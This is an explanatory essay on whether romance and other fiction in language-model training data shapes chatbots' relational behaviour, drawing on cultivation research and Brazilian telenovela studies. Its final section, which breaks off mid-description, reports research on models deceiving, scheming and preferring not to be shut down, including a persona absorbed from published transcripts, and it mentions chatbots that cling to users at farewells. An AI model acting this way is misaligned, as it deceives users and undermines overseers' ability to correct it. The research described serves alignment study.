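# Fiction in training data and the relational goals and scripts of AI systems

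## Relationship scripts, training data and what a fair comparison needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, some of which is fiction. Researchers in psychology and communication have spent decades studying whether romantic films, television and novels change what people expect of their own relationships. Do the stories in the models' training data similarly shape how the models behave towards users, and does the research on people help predict the answer?

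Suppose someone spends an hour telling a chatbot about a bad week at work, then types that it is late and time for bed. The chatbot could reply like a character in a romance who is reluctant to part, confesses that the evening meant something and pleads for five more minutes. It could reply like a therapist ending a session, with a summary of what came up and a thought to hold on to until next time. Or it could just say thanks and good night, as a shop assistant would at the till. Training text contains many examples of each kind of parting, and the user's message does not determine which one the chatbot will follow.

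### Scripts and goals

The word "script" in this sense comes from the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), they tried to explain how readers fill in what a story leaves out. A reader who is told that a man ordered soup and left a big tip assumes that the soup arrived and that he ate it. Schank and Abelson proposed that people store familiar situations as ordered sequences of events, with roles (customer, waiter), props and a usual ending, and that a detail or two is enough to bring the rest to mind. They wrote such sequences into computer programs by hand, whereas a language model has to pick up the regularities from text.

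The sociologists John Gagnon and William Simon had made the related argument in *Sexual Conduct* (1973) that people learn what to do next from scripts, because desire alone is not enough to guide them. In later work they distinguished between the storylines a culture offers, the version two people work out together, and the private version in one person's head. A romantic film supplies a cultural storyline, while surveys of its viewers mostly measure private beliefs. A chatbot's replies are closest to the version two parties work out together. This difference is one reason why results on people and models are not directly comparable.

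A relational script is a learned expectation of how a relationship or an encounter unfolds, such as who confides, who pursues and how a parting goes. In *From Love at First Sight to Soul Mate*, a study of romantic comedies and their viewers, Hefner and Wilson (2013) similarly describe the romantic ideal as a set of expectations about how a relationship should form, develop and last. Its usual themes are that love overlooks flaws, that there is one right partner, that people can fall in love at first sight and that love overcomes every obstacle. Beliefs like these imply a sequence of actions. For example, if love overcomes every obstacle, then a partner's refusal is an obstacle, and the expected response is to persist.

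A relational goal is what a party tends to seek from a relationship, such as closeness, approval, continued contact or the other party's independence. Saying that a person "seeks" something implies that they want it, but applied to a model the word describes only behaviour. A model seeks continued contact if its replies tend to produce it across situations that differ in other ways, whether or not the model feels anything.

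A script would show up in the order of moves, so a researcher could collect a few thousand farewells and check whether a compliment comes before the request to stay. A goal would instead appear as the same tendency across different situations. Suppose one user says goodnight, another mentions taking a month off from the app, and a third wonders whether to talk to a friend instead. A model that has learned only a romantic farewell script would behave oddly with the first user and normally with the others, whereas a model whose replies favour continued contact would discourage all three from leaving or turning to a friend, in different words each time. The difference also matters for fixing the problem, since training a model on better farewells might correct the script without changing the goal.

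### How fiction gets into a model

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous corpus, adjusting it after each error. This produces a base model, which will continue any document. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a base model already works as a crude assistant if the document looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. In post-training, developers use dialogues of that kind to adjust the model until its replies suit them. The character who speaks in those replies is called the Assistant.

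Most developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training data, defines midtraining as a stage that trains the model on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data, with smaller and smaller adjustments, and is meant to improve particular skills such as mathematics.

The clearest public example of the whole sequence is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining on 100 billion, followed by a short stage on long documents. In post-training, the model imitates example replies, then learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and finally earns rewards for good ones (reinforcement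 learning). The pretraining mixture contains no collection of novels. Web pages make up 76% of it, and the rest is academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopaedias.

Fiction therefore reaches Olmo 3's pretraining mainly through the web, as posted stories, excerpts and plot summaries. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists fandom.com, which hosts encyclopaedias of fictional worlds, among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that open corpora rely on. A plot summary leaves out a story's prose but keeps its relational script, such as who falls for whom, who betrays whom and who comes back. Midtraining emphasises code, mathematics and question answering rather than fiction, though its ordinary web text may contain some.

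Post-training adds another kind of fiction. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, about three quarters of them derived from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, classified 573,453 English conversations from WildChat and found that 34% asked for fiction. Of those, 49% asked for fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit. A small group of heavy users accounts for much of the total, and counting one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction to 7.1%. Ettinger and colleagues screened adult sites out of Olmo 3's pretraining data, yet Hamilton and Mimno found adult stories in the post-training data. Stories there are usually the Assistant's answer to a request, so they train the model to act as an author.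 In roleplay the Assistant speaks as the character, which makes the distinction between author and character less clear.

### What the known corpora contain

BookCorpus is the best-documented collection of fiction used as training data, and one of the oldest. It consists of novels self-published for free on Smashwords, and it helped to train OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, an early and influential language model. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined a copy and found that romance was the largest genre, with 26.1% of the 11,038 listed books, compared with 13.6% for fantasy. Romance made up 16.0% of everything publicly listed on Smashwords in 2021. The BookCorpus count needs some care, because only 7,185 of the books were unique and the same novel could appear in several genre folders. One novel was tagged "alpha male"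 and "submissive female", which explicitly describes a relational script.

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested how novels like these affect a model. They trained BERT twice on two billion words, once on Wikipedia alone and once with novels replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text. The version trained with novels was slightly worse at guessing hidden words in Wikipedia articles (63% right against 65%) but much better in novels it had not seen (66% against 54%). Even within Wikipedia, it did better on words such as *you*, *her*, *want*, *know* and *would*. Roland and So then picked out fifty passages, each by a different author, where training on novels had helped most. All had several characters interacting, nearly all included at least one man and one woman, and most came at a turning point in the plot.

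That is good evidence that fiction teaches a model how people interact in text. It provides little evidence about the model's disposition, since BERT has no Assistant persona and the test was word prediction. A model can accurately predict a jealous lover's next line without ever talking that way to a user.

Later corpora are larger and more mixed. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found about 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA, roughly a third of them fiction. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl by topic and by format. Creative writing (stories, novel chapters, poems, lyrics) made up 1.9% of the text, and pages about social life, which includes family, friends and relationships, made up 4.8%.

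Curation can change these shares substantially. Filtering for educational pages cut social life to 1.3%, and filtering for text that resembles chatbot conversations raised creative writing to 5.4%. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture that would produce the best results on a test of academic knowledge, social life fell to 0.1%. A developer optimizing for test scores could unintentionally remove most of a corpus's material about relationships.

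The share of Olmo 3's pretraining documents labeled "Literature" also doesn't measure how much fiction the model saw. Hamilton and Mimno report that 33 million of the 3.89 billion documents, under 1%, carry the label. But Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages with the topic scheme from *Organize the Web*, which puts criticism, linguistics and philosophy under "Literature" and a book excerpt about a first date under social life.

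Relationship stories in training data also come from sources other than fiction. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus, for narrative features. Reddit posts and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg both scored high on conflict and on telling events from one person's point of view. A model may well learn how break-ups go from people describing their own, so an experiment that attributes this to novels has to rule that out. Johnson and colleagues oversampled narrative text, so their data cannot give the share of stories in the corpus, and they did not test any effect on behaviour.

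A type of text's share of the training data is a poor guide to its influence. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, for 20,000 stories in all. Half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words such as *Elias*, *keeper* and *lighthouse*. In Olmo 3's post-training data, fewer than 4% of the stories contain any of those words. The figure rises from 3.0% in the example replies to 8.0% in preference tuning and 10.9% in reinforcement learning, which are later steps. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training favours the most innocuous stories, but they have not tested this. If a few thousand stories can influence plots this much, counting the romance novels in the training data will not show how a chatbot says goodbye to its users.

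These figures all describe corpora that outsiders have been able to inspect. The leading laboratories do not publish their data mixtures, so there is no public figure for the share of romance in the text used to train ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Ettinger and colleagues note that the pretraining and midtraining data are undisclosed even for the downloadable models used in the main open work on reinforcement learning.

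### Reading the sizes of effects

Studies of people and studies of models report their results in different units, and three of them come up constantly.

A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If hours of romantic film watched and belief in soul mates correlate at *r* = 0.10, and both follow a bell curve, then about 53 of every 100 people in the heavier-watching half will be above the median on belief, compared with 47 of every 100 in the lighter-watching half. Even if the link is real, it could be useless for guessing what any one viewer believes.

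A standardised difference, *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups (the standard deviation). If people who have just watched a romance rate "there is one right person for me" at an average of 4.3 out of 7, others average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to an *r* of about 0.10.

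Experiments on models more often give results in percentage points. If a chatbot tries to prolong 10 of 100 goodbyes before extra training and 15 of 100 after it, the rise is 5 percentage points. This is also a 50% rise, which sounds much larger.

Effect sizes from studies of people and studies of models can't be compared directly, because *d* divides a difference in means by the spread of scores. In a study of people, that spread is between individuals. A thousand replies from one model all come from one training run and may vary very little, which can make *d* very large for a shift that a user would hardly notice.

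### Five predictions from research on people

If the research on people carries over to models, the following should hold.

1. More exposure shifts expectations, but only slightly. Extra romance in the training text should nudge a model's farewells towards the romantic script without transforming them.
2. A message that recurs across genres counts for more than any one genre. This is the heart of cultivation theory, the idea that long exposure to a medium's recurring messages moves people's picture of the world towards them. If thrillers, sitcoms and love songs all treat persistence as proof of love, a model should absorb that before it absorbs anything peculiar to romance novels.
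3. People take after characters who resemble them. For the Assistant, fictional AIs and helpers should then matter more than human lovers.
4. Absorption in a story strengthens its effect, and knowing that it is fiction gives little protection. A label that marks a story as invented should not stop a model from learning its script. What absorption would mean for a model is much less clear.
5. Direct experience weakens what stories have taught. The nearest thing a model has to experience is post-training on conversations, so that stage should wear the effect down.

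### Where the analogy strains

Someone who already believes in soul mates may watch more romantic comedies, so if viewing and belief are correlated, either could be causing the other. The effect of fiction is easier to isolate in a model, because an experimenter can control exactly what goes into the training text and compare the results.

A small effect of fiction on people probably doesn't imply a small effect on a model. People also learn about relationships from experience, such as watching their parents argue or being turned down, which can limit how much a film influences them. A base model learns only from text, so only other documents can limit the influence of fiction in its training data.

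A model in pretraining also has to predict every character, including villains, whereas a viewer can root for the heroine and care little about her rival. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has him write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it needs some representation of envy and of how an envious friend behaves, but it needs an equally good representation of Linda. Exposure alone therefore does not determine which character's habits the Assistant will end up with. Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model, the view that post-training selects and refines one of these many characters.

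A fair test of the five predictions would start from one model and train copies of it, one on stories that carry a relational script and another on the same amount of other text. Roland and So used roughly this design with their pair of BERT models. A third copy would get the same script in non-fiction, such as advice columns or forum posts, to separate the effect of fiction from the effect of the script. The researchers would then measure how the Assistant behaves in ordinary conversation rather than ask it for a love story, because a model can write a possessive lover on request without acting possessively toward the user.

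## What repeated exposure to romantic stories does to people

Researchers cannot observe how the same person would have turned out without romantic films, so they have mostly compared people who already watch a lot of them with people who watch few. Much of this work draws on cultivation theory, which George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed from the late 1960s. Gerbner was more interested in how years of similar programmes affect a whole population than in how one programme affects one viewer. His theory is therefore a natural source of predictions about a model trained on millions of stories.

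### How cultivation works

Gerbner and his colleagues counted what recurred in American television programmes and found far more violence than in American life. They then asked people how much television they watched, along with questions to which television and official statistics suggested different answers, such as how likely a person is to become a victim of violence. Gerbner measured cultivation by how much more often heavy viewers gave the "television answer" than light viewers did. *Does Television Viewing Cultivate Unrealistic Expectations About Marriage?* (Segrin and Nabi, 2002) summarises the results: heavy viewers overestimated how common serious crime was and were more likely to think that people cannot be trusted.

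The same procedure works for romance. A researcher can count how often couples on screen fall in love at first sight, ask viewers whether they believe in it, and check whether those who watch more are more likely to believe in it.

Gerbner measured total hours of viewing rather than hours of any one genre because he thought all genres shared the same storytelling conventions. On this view, a person could absorb the romantic script without ever choosing to watch a romance.

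The psychologist L. J. Shrum proposed that memory explains why heavy and light television viewers differ in how common they think things are. People usually judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. Someone who watches hospital dramas every night can recall many affairs between doctors, and doesn't usually stop to exclude the fictional ones. Two findings fit this account. Heavy viewers answer faster, as they would if they had examples ready. And in experiments from 1998, Shrum, Robert Wyer and Thomas O'Guinn had some people think about their television viewing before they answered, and in that group the estimates of heavy and light viewers no longer differed.

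Ease of recall is a good explanation of how people estimate frequencies, such as the share of couples who fell in love at first sight. It less obviously explains ideals such as "There will be only one real love for me", an item from a common questionnaire on romantic beliefs, because these aren't estimates of how often something happens. Shrum suggested that people form such attitudes while they watch, and more strongly when the story absorbs them. Most romance studies measure ideals, but the best evidence for the ease-of-recall explanation comes from questions about frequency.

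### What romantic comedies reward

Hefner and Wilson had six students code 52 of the highest-grossing romantic comedies from 1998 to 2008. The students marked every statement of a romantic ideal, such as a character telling another that he is the perfect guy, and every "challenge", meaning a practical or sceptical remark about love. They found 739 challenges and 375 ideals, or roughly one challenge every eight minutes and one ideal every fourteen.

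However, other characters reacted more favourably to the ideals than to the challenges. They rewarded 56% of the ideals, for example with agreement or a kiss, and punished 20%. They rewarded 27% of the challenges and punished 49%, for example by getting angry or walking out. In 39 of the 52 films the plot as a whole confirmed an ideal, and in 32 of those the ideal was that love conquers all. Hefner and Wilson think the challenges are there to create tension for the ending to resolve.

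The script of a romantic comedy usually includes objections to the romance. Someone raises a sensible doubt about the relationship and suffers for it, and the relationship succeeds anyway. Judged only by counting sentences, these films would seem sceptical about romance. A filter that scores a training corpus sentence by sentence could make the same mistake, because it would miss which attitude the plot rewards.

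Hefner and Wilson also relied on Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, which explains why rewards matter. Bandura found that people are more likely to imitate behaviour they see rewarded than behaviour they see punished. If he is right, viewers should adopt the ideals in these films, even though they hear the objections more often.

### What the surveys of viewers found

Segrin and Nabi surveyed 285 students in the south-western United States. They chose students who had never married so that expectations of marriage could not come from experience. Each student first wrote a page describing an imaginary marriage to a close friend. Happiness came up in 65% of the essays, successful conflict resolution in 59% and getting on well with the in-laws in 35%. The students then filled in scales on love and marriage, and reported how many hours of television they watched and how regularly they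 watched four genres: romantic comedies, soap operas, daytime talk shows and reality shows about relationships.

The table gives the main results as standardised regression coefficients (β). A β of .23 means that students one standard deviation apart in their viewing of these genres differed on average by .23 standard deviations in the outcome, after allowing for sex, age and total viewing.

| Outcome | Romantic genres (β) | Total hours of television (β) |
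|---|---|---|
| Passionate, romantic style of love | .15 | −.01 |
| Idealistic expectations of intimacy | .23 | −.13 |
| Fantasising about marriage | .39 | −.07 |
| Intention to marry and stay married | .26 | −.09 |

All four coefficients for the romantic genres are statistically significant, but for total viewing only the −.13 coefficient is. Students who watched more romance had more idealistic expectations, while those who watched more television overall had, if anything, less idealistic ones, which fits poorly with Gerbner's theory. Segrin and Nabi concluded that television as a whole presents a conflicted picture of marriage and that researchers should measure viewing by genre. They cited a 1991 survey of high-school seniors by Nancy Signorielli, in which heavier viewers were slightly more likely to question marriage as a way of life and also slightly more likely to expect to marry.

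The largest coefficient in the table, for the fantasising scale, is also the least convincing. The scale's items include having put a lot of thought into what kind of wedding one would like and often talking about romantic relationships. A student who loves weddings is likely to agree with these and also to watch *A Wedding Story*, the questionnaire's example of a reality show about relationships, so the correlation may show little more than an interest in weddings. The intimacy scale, with a coefficient of .23, is closer to a relational script because its items are about what partners should do, such as talk openly about everything.

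Hefner and Wilson expected to find something similar for films. They asked 335 students how often they had seen each of 20 popular romantic comedies, hidden in a longer list of action films and dramas, and how far they agreed with 15 romantic beliefs. After they controlled for background and general film viewing, how often students had seen the comedies hardly predicted their overall belief (β = .06, not significant). Of the three ideals tested, it predicted only idealisation of one's partner (β = .14). That result is fragile because its *p* value was .042, just under the usual cut-off of .05, and four independent tests have almost a one in five chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Weighting each film by the number of ideals its characters voiced made no meaningful difference.

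Total film viewing did predict romantic belief (β = .16), the opposite of Segrin and Nabi's pattern and much closer to Gerbner's. Hefner and Wilson suggest that romantic ideals are so common in Western culture, from *Avatar* to Disney cartoons, that romantic comedies add little. Students who watched romantic comedies to learn from them also held stronger romantic beliefs (β = .16), regardless of how many they had seen. They may have learned more from each film, or people who already believed in romance may have been more likely to think they could learn from the films.

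Romantic comedies may have an effect despite the weak result. Hefner and Wilson calculated that their sample gave them only a 43% chance of detecting a small effect, which they defined as equivalent to a correlation of about .14.

A larger survey, *The Bridget Jones Effect*, examined whether people who consume more romantic media are more afraid of being single. It is named after the heroine of a film comedy who has that fear. Among the 821 participants, aged 18 to 25, there was no significant link overall between romantic media and fear of being single, but there was one among single women. Romantic stories may matter more to people whose situation they describe. It is just as possible that single women who fear staying single look for stories in which someone like them finds a partner.

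More recent surveys have the same limitation. *Romance Media Could Alter Perceptions of Relationships, Study Says* (University of Mississippi, 2024) describes a survey on romance films from the American cable channel Hallmark. The researcher reports that heavier viewers believe more in soul mates and love at first sight, and are more likely to think that men and women can never be just friends. She says she is not claiming the films cause these beliefs. Shoemaker (2026) used two surveys to ask undergraduate women about their exposure to romance novels and whether they think sexual compatibility is destined or can be developed. These are good questions about relational scripts, but a survey of this kind cannot establish whether the novels came before the beliefs.

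### What an average correlation of .107 amounts to

Any one of these surveys could mislead, so it helps to compare them with the whole field. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples, going back to the 1970s. The average was .107, and it varied little between decades or topics. An earlier analysis by Morgan and Shanahan, covering the first twenty years of research, found an average of .09. The .107 figure is the best available first guess for a new topic, but it is not specific to romance, because cultivation researchers have studied violence more than any other subject.

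A correlation of .107 is small. Squaring it gives .0114, so differences in viewing account for about 1% of the variation in people's beliefs. Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin devised a way to picture such correlations. If half of a group of 100 heavy viewers and 100 light viewers hold a belief, a correlation of .107 means that about 55 of the heavy viewers and 45 of the light viewers hold it (50 plus or minus half of 10.7). This method treats viewing and belief as yes-or-no. For scores that follow a bell curve, the difference is smaller, about 53 against 47.

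The coefficients in Segrin and Nabi's table for romantic genres are all larger than this, possibly because a genre has a more consistent message than television as a whole. But Hermann and colleagues' 2021 analysis of the whole field found that total viewing had a stronger effect than genre viewing, although the gap has shrunk over time. The narrowing would make sense if heavy viewers in the 1970s all watched much the same programmes and heavy viewers now do not. This explanation can be tested on social media, where every user sees a different selection. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average effect of .123, with larger effects in studies of specific types of content than in studies of general use.

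Pretraining a language model resembles total viewing, since the model learns from every genre in the corpus. Finetuning it on a few hundred romances is more like a devoted fan's viewing of one genre. Gerbner's argument implies that total viewing should matter more, and early research mostly supports this, but evidence from romance television and social media gives some reason to doubt it.

### Whether viewing causes the beliefs

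In 1980, two sociologists, Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes, separately reanalysed the national survey data behind Gerbner's results and challenged his conclusions. Heavy viewers in the United States were on average older, poorer and less educated than light viewers, and any of these could make someone more afraid of crime. Gerbner's team had mostly allowed for such factors one at a time. When Hughes allowed for several at once, most of the links with viewing disappeared or changed direction. Hirsch also divided viewers more finely and found that people who watched no television were often more fearful than light viewers, while the heaviest viewers were often less fearful than those who watched somewhat less. If television caused fear, fear should have risen steadily with viewing.

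Gerbner and his colleagues replied that an average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose that 20% of well-educated light viewers and 60% of less educated light viewers fear crime, while the figure for heavy viewers is 40% in both groups. If the groups are the same size, viewing and fear are uncorrelated overall, even though fear is 20 percentage points higher among heavy viewers in the first group and 20 points lower in the second. Gerbner called this mainstreaming, because heavy viewers from different backgrounds end up with similar views. He also argued that television should have the most influence where it matches a person's own life, as it would for single women watching films about single women. He called this resonance.

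Hirsch objected that a theory with both resonance and mainstreaming can explain any result, because a stronger link in some group counts as resonance and a weaker or reversed one counts as mainstreaming. The objection is a good one when researchers pick the group after seeing the data. It no longer applies if they predict where the effect will appear and in which direction, for example by preregistering the study (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data). The link among single women in *The Bridget Jones Effect* would be much more persuasive if someone predicted it this way and found it again.

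Self-selection is harder to deal with. Segrin and Nabi concede that people with idealised views of marriage may choose romantic programmes because the programmes match those views. They suggest that the views may come from childhood fairy tales and Disney films, or from parents who hid their quarrels. A one-off survey cannot separate these possibilities. Researchers can control only for factors they have measured, and Segrin and Nabi measured sex and age but not, for instance, whether a student's parents had divorced.

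Another concern is that people usually report both their viewing and their beliefs on the same form. Someone who tends to agree with statements will agree that they often watch soap operas and also that partners should tell each other everything. Segrin and Nabi's study partly avoids this problem because students also wrote essays, and coders counted the idealistic themes in them. Romance viewing still correlated with the number of themes, but at .19, less than half its correlation of .42 with the fantasising scale. The 2021 analysis, which covered all of cultivation research, likewise found larger effects in questionnaire data than in data from other methods.

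It also found larger effects in smaller samples, which is a typical sign of publication bias. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, while in a sample of 1,000 about .06 is enough. If studies without significant results tend to go unpublished, the small studies that are published will overstate the correlation. The true average could therefore be lower than .107, although the figure has been steady enough over five decades that bias seems unlikely to explain all of it.

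Defenders of cultivation theory have long argued that a small correlation can still matter. Gerbner compared it to climate, where a change of a few degrees in the average temperature can bring on an ice age. A small shift in the average can also cause a proportionally large change in how many people hold a rare belief. If an attitude is so extreme that only 2.3% of light viewers hold it, and heavy viewers' scores follow the same bell curve but average 0.2 standard deviations higher (roughly what a correlation of .107 implies), then about 3.6% of heavy viewers will hold it, an increase of more than half. Gerbner also argued that surveys understate television's influence because light viewers live in the same culture and hear the same stories second-hand from friends, so comparing them with heavy viewers misses any effect the two groups share.

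The first argument works only if the correlation is causal. If people simply choose programmes that suit them, the effect is zero however large the population. The second may well be true, but it is almost impossible to test on people, because no comparable group has grown up without the culture's stories. Roland and So's pair of BERT models is the kind of comparison Gerbner lacked. The first argument may be stronger for a chatbot than for television, because the same trained model answers everyone. If training made its replies clingy in an extra 1% of goodbyes, that would be 10,000 more clingy replies per million goodbyes.

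### Telenovelas and family life in Brazil

The best evidence that television stories can change family life comes from Brazil. The average number of children per woman there fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, without any government policy to reduce it, while the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined whether the country's telenovelas had contributed to this decline. These evening serials typically draw 60 to 80 million viewers each, and one network, Rede Globo, made almost all of them.

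La Ferrara and colleagues examined 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one. This was partly because a novela usually followed four or five families, and the writers had to keep the number of characters manageable. The novelas did not explicitly promote family planning, and for some of the period it was illegal even to advertise contraceptives. If the novelas changed how many children people wanted, they did so through a pattern that writers had created partly for convenience. A training corpus probably contains many patterns that arose this way.

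Globo's signal spread across the country gradually. Of 3,659 areas, 4 received it in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. The timing depended heavily on politics, because governments gave broadcasting licences to their allies, but Globo also reached richer and more developed areas first. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore compared each area with itself before and after the signal arrived, and subtracted the nationwide change.

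Women in areas that received the Brazilian television network Globo had 0.3 fewer children on average than women in areas without it. When researchers compared each area with itself over time, the gap fell to 0.03, so about nine tenths of it had come from lasting differences between the areas. Surveys of romance viewers collect answers from each person only once, so they cannot show how much of a correlation would remain if researchers followed the same people over time.

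La Ferrara and colleagues used the 1991 census to work out the years in which individual women had given birth. Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or about 6% of the average. Two more years of schooling were associated with a similar drop. Coverage had no significant effect among women aged 15 to 24, but the drop was 8% of the average for those aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44. This suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. The result also gives some support to the argument that small effects add up, since a drop of 0.6 percentage points among ten million women would mean 60,000 fewer births a year.

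TV Globo disputed the conclusion, saying that its dramas had reflected the trend towards divorce and smaller families rather than caused it, The Communication Initiative reports. The writers probably were reflecting the trend, since they lived in the same changing country as everybody else, but that doesn't explain the timing. Births in an area began to fall faster only after the signal arrived. Neither Globo's future arrival in an area nor its presence in neighbouring areas predicted lower fertility.

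It is less clear whether the stories or television in general caused the drop in births. People with a new television might spend their evenings differently, or respond to the advertisements. La Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two, but they offer some indirect evidence. Brazil's second network, SBT, relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. But SBT started only in 1980 and had a much smaller audience, so any effect would have been harder to detect. Children's names are stronger evidence. In areas with Globo, there was a 33% chance that the twenty most popular names for babies born in a given year included that of a main character from the year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it. The drop in births was also larger among women close in age to a heroine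 of that year, which may be due to identification, the tendency to take on a character's point of view.

Births fell almost as soon as Globo arrived and then stayed at about the lower level. This timing supports a causal effect but fits cultivation theory less well, because years of accumulating exposure should have produced a decline that kept growing. A few months of novelas may have been enough to show women who already had several children that stopping was normal. These women would have learned from a new example, which is quite different from the slow build-up Gerbner had in mind.

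The standard calculation for studies of this design also has a general problem. When a signal reaches places at different times, the calculation partly compares newly covered areas with areas that have had the signal for years. This can distort the result if the effect changes over time. Chiu and Lan (2023) applied newer methods to 49 published articles that had used the standard calculation. The new estimates were mostly similar but much less certain, and only a small minority of the findings proved highly robust. Chiu and Lan did not test the Brazilian study, whose checks on timing are better than those in many studies, but its estimate of 0.6 points may still be less precise than it looks.

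Divorce is more closely related to relational scripts than fertility is, because it concerns how a relationship ends. Among the heroines of the novelas, 26% were unfaithful to their partners and 12% were divorced or separated, when divorce was rare in Brazil and had only been legal since 1977. Chong and La Ferrara also used the spread of Globo to study divorce. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*, the share of women aged 15 to 49 who were divorced or separated was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher (one or two women per thousand) in areas with Globo's signal. The share also rose by about 0.1 points when the leading character was divorced or unmarried. Chong noted that the data on divorce were less extensive than the data on births.

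These results also suggest that love stories do not always make people more idealistic about marriage. American students who watched more romantic television were more determined to marry and stay married. In Brazil, exposure to serials in which heroines left unhappy marriages or took lovers was associated with slightly more separation. The effect seems to depend on the script, so the label "romance" is not enough to predict how part of a corpus would influence a model.

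In the Brazilian data, births fell most in poorer and less educated households. La Ferrara and colleagues had expected this, because such households had fewer written sources of information and knew fewer people with small families. If that explanation is right, stories most influence people who know little else about the subject. By the same reasoning, novels should influence a base model less if the rest of its corpus contains plenty about marriage.

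## What repeated exposure to stories about AI does to a model

A base model's training data includes far fewer sources on how an AI treats the people it talks to than on marriage. Until chatbots became common, hardly anyone could write about that from experience, so much of what existed was fiction or speculation. The Brazilian results suggest that stories influence people most where they have little else to learn from. If the same is true of models, stories may shape how a model portrays an AI character more than how it portrays a husband. Researchers have also gone further in controlling what a model trains on with stories about AI than with stories about other subjects.

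### Expectations that fulfil themselves

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner proposed that models tend to behave the way their training text depicts AIs behaving. He was concerned about misalignment, which is behaviour that developers and users don't intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Post-training has a model answer as an AI assistant. If most AIs in the training text scheme, then scheming is a likely continuation for that assistant, and predictions that AIs will turn on people help make them do so. Turner had blog posts about AI risk in mind as much as films.

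For this to happen, a model has to adopt in its own replies behavior that it has only seen described in others. There is some evidence that models do this. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers finetuned a model on sentences stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a less artificial case. During training, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments, probably because the published transcripts had ended up in the training data.

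Turner nevertheless told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". Models do misbehave in ways that people had already described online, but he acknowledged that those people may simply have predicted it correctly, or that researchers may find only the behaviour they look for.

Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Turner linked to his essay, doubted that a model needed stories about AI to learn self-preservation or deception. Turner had cited an analysis that traced a model's stated preference for staying switched on to the training passages that had influenced it most. The top passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second most influential passage had no AI in it and described a man, close to dying of thirst, who meets a snake. Without HAL, a model could still learn from human characters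 that people try to stay alive. Another commenter, Raemon, argued that a sufficiently capable AI would discover the uses of deception by itself. Turner replied that the question was how readily a model deceives, not whether it knows that deception exists.

The hypothesis could apply to relationships as well as scheming. In the film *Her* (2013), a man and his operating system fall in love, and she eventually leaves him. If a model learns from such plots how an AI behaves with a lonely user, it has learned a relational script, and by Turner's reasoning the Assistant should tend to follow it. So far, researchers have mostly tested the hypothesis on behaviors such as deception, sabotage and the pursuit of power.

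### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test during pretraining. They trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

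The baseline model trained on unfiltered web text. For the filtered model, Tice and colleagues removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other text. The remaining two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

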